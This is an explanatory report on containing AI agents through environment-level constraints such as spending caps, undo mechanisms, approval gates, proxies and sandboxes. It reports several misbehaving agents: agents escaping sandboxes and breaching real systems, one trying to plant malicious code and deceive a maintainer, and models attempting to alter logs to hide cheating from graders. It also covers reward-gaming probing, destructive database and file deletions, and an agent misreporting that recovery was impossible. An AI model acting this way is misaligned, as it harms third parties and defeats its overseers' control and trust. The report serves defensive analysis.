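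Suppose a payment service checks the spending total and updates it in two separate steps. Twenty agents share a cap of 100 dollars, nothing has been spent, and each agent asks for 100 dollars at the same moment. The service checks all 20 requests before it records any of them. The total is still zero at each check, so the service approves every payment, and the agents spend 2,000 dollars, as much as 20 separate caps of 100 dollars would have allowed.

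More generally, let C be the shared cap, m the largest single payment allowed and k the greatest number of payments that can be in progress at once. The most the agents can spend in the period is

C + (k − 1) × m

When the service approves the last payment, the recorded total including that payment is at most C, but up to k − 1 other payments may be missing from the record. With C = 100 dollars, k = 20 agents and a cap of 10 dollars per transaction, the agents could spend at most 100 + 19 × 10 = 290 dollars. A cap on single payments therefore limits overspending even when the shared counter is faulty.

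The usual fix is to combine the check and the update into one indivisible step. The service reserves the money before it approves the payment, and releases the money if the payment fails. Of the 20 requests for 100 dollars, the first succeeds and the service refuses the other 19.

A signature alone can't enforce a spending limit, because it doesn't show whether an approval has already been used. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, covers signed approvals that anyone can verify offline. It cautions that preventing reuse also requires the system that carries out the action to keep an online record of used approvals. A mandate that allows payment from accounts at two companies also requires a record. Each company might see only its own part of the spending, so they would need to share one record to enforce a single budget.

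### Harms that cost nothing

Spending limits cap only the money an agent spends. If an agent can read a customer database and send email, one message can disclose the whole database for a fraction of a cent. A spending cap of zero would not prevent it, and a limit of three messages in ten minutes would still let the first one through. Limiting message size helps protect a large database but not an access key, which may be only a few dozen characters long.

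Malhotra says his team's testing agent may switch a disabled test back on, because if that was a mistake, the test fails visibly and a person can switch it off again. The team leaves disabling tests to the engineer on duty, because a mistake there can let a bug reach customers while every check still passes. A limit on how often the agent may disable tests would not help much, because one disabled test can be enough to let a bug through.

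Rate limits work best when each action does a small, similar amount of harm, as each deletion in the cleanup did. An owner can sometimes arrange this by limiting something more closely tied to the harm than the number of actions. If a database returns at most 50 customer records a day to an agent, a leak on that day can expose at most 50 customers, however many messages the agent sends. This doesn't work for an agent that has to analyse the entire customer base, because any cap low enough to limit a leak would also keep the agent from doing its job.

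## Actions that can be undone

A rate limit would have stopped Malhotra's cleanup agent early, but it would not have restored the jobs already deleted. Some environments keep a copy of whatever an agent deletes, so after a wrong deletion the owner loses some time instead of the data. The agent can still reach the bad state, but the loss in that state is smaller, so W(E) falls as long as the agent can't interfere with the recovery.

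### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. The paper is about users who change their minds halfway through a task, but the classes apply equally well to mistakes.

| Class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | The world outside the agent stays as it was | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
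| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of some data |

Formally, an action a is reversible if there is an action a⁻¹ such that doing a and then a⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged. A refund is only a compensating action, because the customer was without the money for a while and the bank statement shows both the charge and the refund.

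Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it matters in practice because even a better model can't unsend an email that has already arrived. The way to reduce the need for compensation is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function to a booking service.

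*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a class for actions that are hard to recover from, where a person or an outside process has to help. It counts a restoration as exact only if the system recorded the full earlier state, whoever is acting can already write it back without help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. For example, an audit log might contain every value an agent deleted without giving the agent a way to restore them.

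### The same action in different circumstances

Deleting a file is reversible only if the system saved a copy beforehand. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the arguments and the environment as well as the tool.

Waghmare and Sufi's classifier classifies each tool by its worst effect and lowers the class only for narrowly defined arguments. It treats an unknown tool as irreversible unless trusted information about the tool supports a lower class. An owner can declare that the system copies a private file before each edit, which makes the edit reversible. The classifier doesn't make the copy, and the system must confirm that the copy was made before the call goes ahead.

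Arguments can also mislead. A database query that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

To test how much circumstances matter, the researchers closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor was lost in all three browsers. The researchers also found an exception to their classification of Git commits as reversible. When they undid a commit that completed a merge, Git lost its record that a merge had been in progress.

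### How the techniques work

A snapshot is a copy of a disk, folder or database at one moment. The storage system usually takes snapshots on a schedule, keeps each for a set period and restores one after a mistake. A system can also save the state just before a risky action. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a design in which the model proposes actions to a separate process, which saves the affected state before doing anything destructive. The model can't skip this step because it can't carry out actions itself.

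Version history keeps the earlier versions of a file so that someone can go back to any of them. In Git, a person or an agent commits a version, and Git stores it with a link to the previous one. Uncommitted changes are not in the history.

With delayed deletion, the system hides the item and starts a timer when it receives a delete request. The owner can cancel the deletion until the timer runs out. After that, the system erases the data.

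Staging delays changes until somebody commits them. The system collects the agent's proposed changes and shows how they differ from the current state. An outbox that holds messages for a while delays email in a similar way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work in which holding external actions in a buffer and checking them before release reduced irreversible mistakes.

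Staging helps only if somebody reviews the changes before they are committed. Replit, whose agent builds web applications, lets the agent edit a development database but not the production database, which holds the live data. But when the user publishes the application, Replit applies any structural changes in the development database to the production one, so if the agent deleted a column during development, publishing deletes it from the live data too.

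A database transaction groups several changes so that the database either commits all of them or rolls all of them back. The database cannot roll back changes after committing them. Waghmare and Sufi tried a tool for SQLite databases that committed each update before returning a result, so a later rollback command had nothing to undo.

An ordinary database transaction also can't cover an airline, a hotel and a bank. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains the usual alternative, called a saga, which breaks a long transaction into small ones and gives each a compensating action. A travel booking might go like this:

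1. The program reserves a flight and records "cancel the flight".
2. It books a hotel and records "cancel the hotel".
3. It charges the customer and records "refund the customer".
4. It tries to hire a car, and the hire company refuses.
5. It refunds the customer, cancels the hotel and then cancels the flight.

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that created a folder and put a file in it has to remove the file before the folder. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a transaction system for AI-generated workflows. The system adds the compensating actions to the record without deleting the original steps, so people can still see what went wrong.

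### Which techniques need the agent's cooperation

The environment can impose scheduled snapshots, delayed deletion and staging without the agent's cooperation. When the agent requests a deletion, the storage system controls what happens to the data. Version history often depends on the agent, because an agent that never commits leaves no versions to return to. A scaffold that commits after every edit removes this dependence.

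Whether compensating actions can be relied on depends on who keeps the list of them and runs it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* notes that when the prompt asks an agent built with a framework such as LangGraph to recover, the agent infers what to undo from the conversation and the tool descriptions. An agent that has just made a serious mistake, or is following an injected instruction, may choose the wrong actions or not try to recover. A workflow engine such as AWS Step Functions can run the compensating actions itself, though someone still has to write them correctly. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes this feature as standard in modern engines.

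Many agent products also let users rewind the conversation to an earlier point. Removing messages from the prompt does not reverse a file edit or a request the agent has already sent, and it can lead the agent to repeat an action. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that pays a bill and then goes back to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent has no record of paying, so it pays again. A bank can normally recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generates a new number, so the bank accepts the second payment as a new one. Preventing this would require a record of completed payments stored outside the checkpoint.

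Few researchers have worked on recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 27 have some rollback mechanism and 269 deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory and systems that compensate for a half-finished workflow. Ding and colleagues say that reversing effects on the outside world is rarer still. The survey covers selected research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products have an undo function.

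### Ten thousand records and two hundred emails

Suppose a company has 100,000 customer records and takes a snapshot of the database every hour, on the hour. Staff and customers make 600 changes an hour, spread evenly across the records. At 14:50 an agent that was supposed to close dormant accounts misreads a date and deletes 10,000 active customers. At 14:55 it emails 200 of them to say their accounts are closed. A customer complains, and at 15:20 an engineer stops the agent.

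The 14:00 snapshot contains the deleted records as they were at that time, but the 15:00 snapshot was taken after the deletion. The engineer could restore the whole database from the 14:00 snapshot, but this would discard every change since then, including those that people made after the deletion. That comes to nearly 800 changes over 80 minutes.

Copying only the missing records back into the live database would be better. Everyone else's work survives, and the company loses only the changes made to those 10,000 records between 14:00 and 14:50. If these records account for a tenth of the 600 changes made each hour, about 50 changes are lost. They might include a new delivery address, a payment or a customer's request not to be contacted, and the company may have no list of whom to ask. Any deleted customers who joined after 14:00 are not in the snapshot.

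Restoring from an hourly snapshot can lose up to an hour of writes, depending on how long before the deletion the snapshot was taken. If the database also keeps a log of every change, the engineer can replay the log up to the moment before the deletion and recover the 50 changes as well.

Restoring a snapshot cannot unsend the 200 emails. The company can send a correction, which is a compensating action, but some customers may already have moved to a competitor. Restoring the whole database could make things worse if the company records its outgoing mail there. The restored copy would not include the 200 messages, so the company might not know who needs a correction, and a program that sends overdue notices might send them again.

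An outbox that held messages for 30 minutes would have released these at 15:25, five minutes after the engineer stopped the agent. She could have deleted all 200. With a 15-minute delay, they would all have gone out before anyone complained.

### The PocketOS deletion

The route an agent takes can matter a great deal, as a real case shows. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database. The founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Tom's Hardware, said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and that the backups stored with the database were lost too. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours.

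Abdelwahab gives the host's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database. It decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and sent Railway a single request.

Railway would have kept the same volume (the virtual disk holding the database) for 48 hours if a person had deleted it from the dashboard, but deletions through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference. In the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions from the dashboard.

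PocketOS got all its data back. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had spread to the backups in a way that made them look unavailable, but Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre fire. He doesn't say which copy the data came from. The recovery needed Railway's staff, so PocketOS could not have counted on it as it could on an undo button.

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, announces that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Railway also delays deleting the backups, and Abdelwahab writes that it will reconsider how it presents the choice of token, since one with narrower permissions was available. These delays would have made this accident easy to reverse. But if a database is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end on Sunday afternoon, and a company that doesn't use the database at weekends might not notice until Monday.

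An agent's account of what can be recovered is also unreliable. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's agent deleted a user's production data in July 2025 and then told him a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually.

### Sorting actions before they run

An environment that can identify in advance which actions it can undo can let the agent take those freely and ask a person about the rest. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that does this. They classified 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers, labelling 333 as changing nothing and 115 as irreversible. The gate asks for approval of any action that is compensable or harder to undo. Once an agent has read data, the gate also treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an allowlist.

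The researchers applied this gate to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the customer-service test τ²-bench. Attackers had planted instructions in 949 of the runs. The attack succeeded in 47 of those, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes, would have stopped 18. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule.

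All 11 additional attacks depended on how the gate treats web page fetches. An agent can disclose private data by fetching a page, because it can put the data in the address it requests. When the researchers counted fetches as ordinary reads, the gate also caught 18 attacks. The improvement therefore came from watching for disclosure, not from knowing which changes could be reversed.

Both rules trigger about 1.6 approval requests per run, so people would face many requests even without the nine extra ones. Only 119 of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent originally succeeded would have finished without a request, and people who see that many requests soon approve them without reading. The replay also can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, and all the runs used one old model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

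The labels are the weakest part of the study. Both authors work at Two Much Labs, the Singapore company that publishes the classifier, and Sufi was the only person who reviewed the labels. For 139 of the 148 rated tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. Even so, the ratings matched the original labels for only 75 tools. Of the 31 tools labelled exactly reversible, Sufi agreed about one and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. The gate doesn't require approval for tools in that class, so wrong labels there would matter most.

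A stricter gate blocks any change that has no known way to be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models in three kinds of customer-service work, and average scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and type of work. Weaker models often did better on airline tasks with the gate, which may have blocked some of their bad bookings. On retail tasks, the score of Qwen3.5-27B fell from 0.38 to 0.17. The gate blocks irreversible changes even when a customer legitimately wants them. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the gate prevented.

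### What recovery depends on

Someone has to notice the mistake while a good copy still exists. Railway keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. If an owner uses all three schedules and discovers an error after ten days, every daily backup from before the error has expired. The best remaining copy is a weekly one, which may be up to a week older than the error. After 40 days, the owner has to use a monthly backup. Corrupted data is more dangerous than missing data because people are less likely to notice a wrong postcode than an empty table.

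The agent must also be unable to change or delete the saved copy. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts a case from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. The agent followed them while clearing them out and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the store where Git kept old versions, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents. The story rests on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, but any project has this weakness if its only history is in a folder the agent can write to. A copy on GitHub would have survived, provided the agent's token didn't give it permission to delete that copy.

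An agent's mistake is harder to undo once other people have made further changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then restored the original file. This removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. A merge that compared the original, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

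In another test, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. This also deleted the new row, but a check against the original state would have passed because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A recovery test therefore also has to check that later legitimate work survives. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* lists interleaved actions by several agents as an open problem, because undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

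### Disclosure

No technique for undoing actions works on information that has reached someone else. A company can delete a public post or make a shared folder private again, but people who read the contents still know them and may have kept copies. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify intentionally delivering content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message, and their system doesn't let an owner assign it a lower class.

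Revoking a leaked access key comes closest to undoing a leak. The key remains public but no longer grants access, so revoking it before a stranger uses it prevents further harm. There is no similar remedy for a customer's leaked medical history, because it cannot be replaced.

Snapshots and old versions also add to what an agent could disclose. If the developer removes an access key from her code but Git keeps the earlier version, an agent that can read the history can still find the key. Backups therefore need protection against reading as well as deletion.

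## How an agent's training and capability test the constraints

A backup protects data only while the agent can't reach the backup, and every other constraint also depends on its enforcement staying intact. Enforcement can block an agent whatever its intentions, but some agents may be better than others at getting past it.

The case for environment-level constraints therefore contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. Disposition-independence means that a constraint doesn't rely on what the agent is inclined to do. Capability-independence means that it is equally unlikely to fail whichever agent it contains. The bound W(E) requires only disposition-independence, but it applies only while enforcement works.

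Let q be the probability that an agent gets past the enforcement in one run. If this takes a deliberate attempt, then

q = t × s

The probability that an agent bypasses a constraint during a run is q = t × s, where t is the probability that it makes an attempt and s is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Training and prompts mostly affect t, while capability mostly affects s. If an agent makes an attempt in 1 run in 100, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, q is 1 in 10,000. A new model that tries ten times as often, and whose attempts succeed ten times as often, raises q to 1 in 100, even if nobody changes the sandbox.

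### One boundary, four models

The most direct way to test whether constraints hold regardless of a model's disposition is to keep the enforcement fixed and change the model. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) did this in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, using a method called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), in which a proxy sits between an agent's tools and the systems they use. The proxy can refuse a request, hold it for an outside decision or narrow it, for example to one team's records. It can also remove records and fields from the response before the model reads it. The data owner sets the maximum access any agent can have, and a separate policy for each agent can only reduce it.

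The researchers prove that an added restriction never gives an agent more access, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. Every request and response goes through the proxy, which learns the agent's identity from a source the agent can't alter.
2. The policies stay fixed while the proxy decides on a call, and it refuses any call that the owner's policy doesn't permit.
3. The system behind the proxy applies the agent's search terms and the policy's restrictions together. If it can't, the proxy refuses the call.
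4. When the proxy removes a field from an update, the stored value stays as it was.
5. Approvals and records of past events come from a trusted source, and a held call has no effect while it waits.

Researchers tested OBPE on 71 tasks in imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The experiment had 3,621 trials. The table gives the average rates for the three setups used with all four models.

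| Outcome | No data rules | Six rules in the prompt | Six rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent completed a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Final answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent fulfilled the request | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed useful work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

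The rules in the prompt made the agents' answers more discreet but had little effect on what the agents read or changed. With OBPE, none of the four models made a forbidden change, and security failures of all kinds fell by 32 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Almost no failures remained with OBPE, so this range mostly reflects differences in how the models behaved without it. This pattern is expected if OBPE works regardless of a model's disposition.

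Agents fulfilled fewer requests with OBPE, partly because some requests were for things the policy forbids. Safe, useful completions rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, or from 22.1% to 54.4% when a second model graded the same work. The tasks came from a security test, and only five of the 71 should have passed through the proxy unchanged, so the results don't show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work. The researchers work for Redpanda, which has its own production version of OBPE.

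The experiment supports disposition-independence but hardly tests capability-independence. In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker who could rephrase its requests for up to 15 turns. Security failures occurred in 74.9% of the completed runs without OBPE and 0.9% of those with it. But the attacker knew nothing about the policy and didn't look for faults in the proxy's software. It put pressure on the agent, which had no way to provide what the proxy had withheld.

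Even so, two findings suggest that capability matters. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full version of OBPE, the final answer contained a protected email address that had never reached the agent. The agents had worked it out from a person's name and the usual format of the company's addresses. An agent that guesses better would presumably do this more often, even with the proxy working as designed. The researchers also found that their imitation backend had mishandled combined searches in 116 trials, contrary to the third assumption, and had widened the search in 65 of them. Leaving these trials out barely changes the results, but the researchers had not anticipated the fault, even in a small, controlled system.

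### What OpenAI found in its training runs

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped an isolated environment and got into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then reviewed the training of the models involved, including the internal research model that drove most of the activity.

OpenAI found that during part of one of the training runs that contributed to this model, agents increasingly probed their environment for access or tools that the task hadn't provided. They were particularly likely to do this when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Probing sometimes helped an agent finish its task and earn a reward, which would have reinforced the habit. For example, one agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original gained access to the original, copied it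 and received a reward.

The model learned to probe during end-to-end training, without any programmer writing a probing step into the scaffold. As a result, t rose over the course of training. Training of this kind may also raise s, because it rewards attempts that work and so gives the model practice at finding real faults.

Unsolvable tasks seem to have made probing more likely. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test set. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI had allowed some of them far more reasoning than its products do, to measure the most the models could achieve.

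These associations don't establish what caused the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see how the behaviour changes. Without such tests, it is hard to say how much the rewards contributed.

OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, Codex's production scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for research. A system prompt can't remove any state from R(E), but it can apparently make the agent try to cross the boundary much less often. It may help least during a prompt injection, when an attacker is trying to get the agent to ignore it.

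The same models failed against at least one other boundary. They sometimes tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. So s depends on the boundary as well as the agent, and a model that can get past one boundary may fail against another.

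### When the internet was already open

Two other organisations found that their agents had attacked real systems without having to break out of a sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

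| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, though the exercise wasn't designed to compare them on this. Some agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

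No agent tried to escape AISI's sandbox or attack its internal systems. The sandbox protected AISI, but R(E) included much of the public internet, where only the agents' dispositions determined what they did.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had meant to keep the models offline, and the prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that ran the tests left the connection open. As with GitLab's flows that ran without their sandbox, the people in charge thought a restriction was being enforced when it was not.

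The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. That fairly describes how the agents got online, but what they did next depended on their dispositions, because no other barrier was in place. Three incidents in different tests are too few to show that newer models behave better.

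### Ten thousand runs

Rare sandbox failures add up over many runs, just as rare successes do for repeated prompt injections. If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

To bring the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs below 1%, the owner would need a failure rate of about one in a million per run. Large developers do far more than 10,000 runs. OpenAI examined millions in its review, and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 100 failures in a million runs.

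The risk depends heavily on whether runs are independent. If 10,000 runs use the same sandbox settings, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that those settings let every agent out, the chance of any failure is only 1 in 10,000, but a failure affects every run. The average number of failures is one, the same as if each run had its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. Agents that leave each other messages or reusable accounts increase the risk, because once one agent finds a fault by luck, the others can easily exploit it.

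A second layer of enforcement can make failures much rarer. Suppose an agent has to get past two layers, each of which fails in 1 run in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together in 1 run in 100 million. Even a second layer that fails in 1 run in 100 would reduce the combined rate to 1 in a million.

Most of this gain disappears if the layers have a weakness in common. Let c be the chance that a shared part fails and takes both layers with it, and let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each layer fails for reasons of its own. Then

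chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

The shared part might be an administrator account that controls both layers. In the last row of the table, each layer still fails in about 1 run in 10,000, but half of those failures come from the shared part.

| Enforcement | Chance of failure per run | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| Two independent layers | 1 in 100 million | 0.01% |
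| Two layers with a shared weakness | About 1 in 20,000 | 39% |

Doubling the number of layers has only halved the failure rate per run. The four isolation mechanisms inside Cowork's virtual machine share a similar weakness, because anyone with administrator rights there can defeat all four.

Independent layers of protection are also harder to build against an agent than against random faults, because an agent that gets past one layer may find passwords or network connections there that help it get past the next. Two layers from different suppliers may therefore fail together more often than their separate records suggest. An owner can't safely multiply their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail without checking what an agent would gain by defeating either layer.

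### Bad sandboxes or capable agents

One explanation for the incidents of 2026 is that the sandboxes were badly built. The chief executive of Coder, writing in TechRadar, calls the idea of an AI escape "a red herring" and argues that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. On his reading of the public information, the agents' only approved way out was through a proxy, whose strength he grades at level 2. As a vendor, he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but a good deal of evidence supports it. AISI had left the internet open on purpose, and Anthropic had left it open by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in May one OpenAI team had noticed agents getting online without permission. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided they didn't need to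 stop the test.

The other explanation is that capable agents find faults nobody knew about, so even a carefully built sandbox may fail to contain them. OpenAI attributes its incident partly to previously unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software. Anthropic has observed that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody had written down.

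The best evidence for this second explanation comes from tests that OpenAI ran after tightening its security. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, reports that the company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* adds that the agents found a vulnerability in Brotli, a compression technology, which affects widely used software such as Node.js. The tests gave the agents source code and configuration details, so their task was easier than that of an agent that encounters the boundary during another task.

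These results weaken Anthropic's advice to trust standard components over home-made ones, because an agent that searches faster or in different places may find faults that human attackers missed. Standard components still seem the safer choice, since the same agent would probably find even more faults in code that nobody has attacked.

Both explanations can be true of the same incident. Capability helps explain why agents found an unknown fault, while the environment's design determines how much they could reach by exploiting it. The first explanation is nearly sufficient for the AISI and Anthropic cases, but the OpenAI case needs both. None of the three cases is evidence against disposition-independence, since no agent got through a working boundary merely by wanting to. Capability-independence looks false, although nobody has yet measured how the failure rate of one fixed sandbox changes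 as models improve.

### Making failures rarer

OpenAI responded mainly by adding layers that don't depend on each other. Its plan puts high-risk code in virtual machines and restricts network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. It also aims to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, which would otherwise be a shared weakness.

Monitoring can add a layer that fails for different reasons than the constraints do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran the replay, so the system may do less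 well against something new.

An alert is useful only if something then stops the agent. On 20 September, a configuration error gave an internal OpenAI model limited internet access during training. According to Diario TI, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work, and a person ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since blocked the route at two independent layers.

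Reducing the number of services an agent can reach leaves fewer places where a fault could matter. OpenAI's July test environment had no direct internet connection, but agents could reach shared services that did. The company now runs frontier training and most evaluations without live internet access. To let models practise browsing, it built what it calls an offline world from stored web pages. Some connections remain because staff need them to operate and monitor the experiments.

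A boundary also needs repeated testing, since an ordinary change to one system can open a gap in another. OpenAI plans to have its own agents attack its research environments continuously. The attacking agents should be at least as capable as the agents the boundary must contain, because a weaker agent's failure to escape is little evidence that a stronger one would fail. Even then, the tests can only find faults, and Anderson's objection to relying on break-in teams also applies to teams of agents. Outside evaluators have cautioned that they haven't verified all of OpenAI's fixes.

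Developers can also reduce t by not rewarding probing during training. OpenAI says it is extending its use of reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for when to intervene in a training run. Removing unsolvable tasks should also help, and AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. OpenAI admits that this is difficult to guarantee for every task at the scale of its training runs.

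Probing is even harder to define. A good agent looks for shortcuts, and a developer whose build tool is missing may be pleased when the agent finds another on the machine. The same search becomes a problem when it turns up someone else's password. Automated graders have to tell these cases apart, and some of the models in the July tests had already tried to deceive such graders. If a grader penalises only the probing it detects, training could reward agents that hide it well.

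## What the constraints cost in capability and usefulness

When OpenAI cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training, it had to build an offline web for them to practise on. Most constraints have similar drawbacks. Some prevent the agent from doing a task, and others only slow it down. Engineers have to write the rules and build the system that enforces them, and security staff may see less of what the agent does. People who set constraints can easily underestimate these drawbacks because they are rarely the users who lose an afternoon to a blocked download.

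### Tasks lost and tasks delayed

The standard example of a lost task is a package download blocked by Codex's closed network. Wiesen says that in the first Windows prototype his team made Git's network commands and package installers fail, so that the user would have to approve anything that went online. The team also placed dummy versions of SSH and SCP, two programs for reaching other computers, where Windows would find them before the real ones. When an install fails, the Lisbon developer can approve it with a click if she is at her desk, but if she has gone home, the whole task may go unfinished.

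Some boundaries rule out a whole class of work. Anthropic moved Cowork's local tool servers out of its virtual machine partly because some of them have to connect to other programs on the user's computer, such as a database. OpenAI considered AppContainer, the sandbox built into Windows, but it suits apps whose exact needs are known in advance, whereas a coding agent may call on any tool the developer has installed.

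OpenAI gave Codex broad read access on Windows because it judged that a tighter limit would interfere too much with the agent's work. The current Windows version runs commands under separate user accounts, and Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile folder. The new design therefore provided a tighter boundary by default, but OpenAI added a setup step to give the accounts read access because even simple reads would otherwise often fail. The sandbox accounts' read access had drawn a complaint in a February GitHub issue, and Gadget Hacks' *OpenAI Codex Windows Sandbox* treats it as unsettled whether the redesign resolves the early complaints.

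Anthropic notes that Cowork is delayed by having to boot a full virtual machine, while Claude Code's sandbox adds little delay. Before Anthropic moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine, a failed boot also left users unable to use Cowork at all. Waiting for a person to approve an action usually takes far longer than either the boot or the sandbox.

### Building, configuring and watching

The Windows sandbox shows how much engineering a boundary can require. Wiesen's team ended up with two new user accounts, firewall rules, a setup program that needs administrator rights and another program just to launch commands. He writes that each piece was necessary, which is believable because programs could ignore the network block in the simpler prototype.

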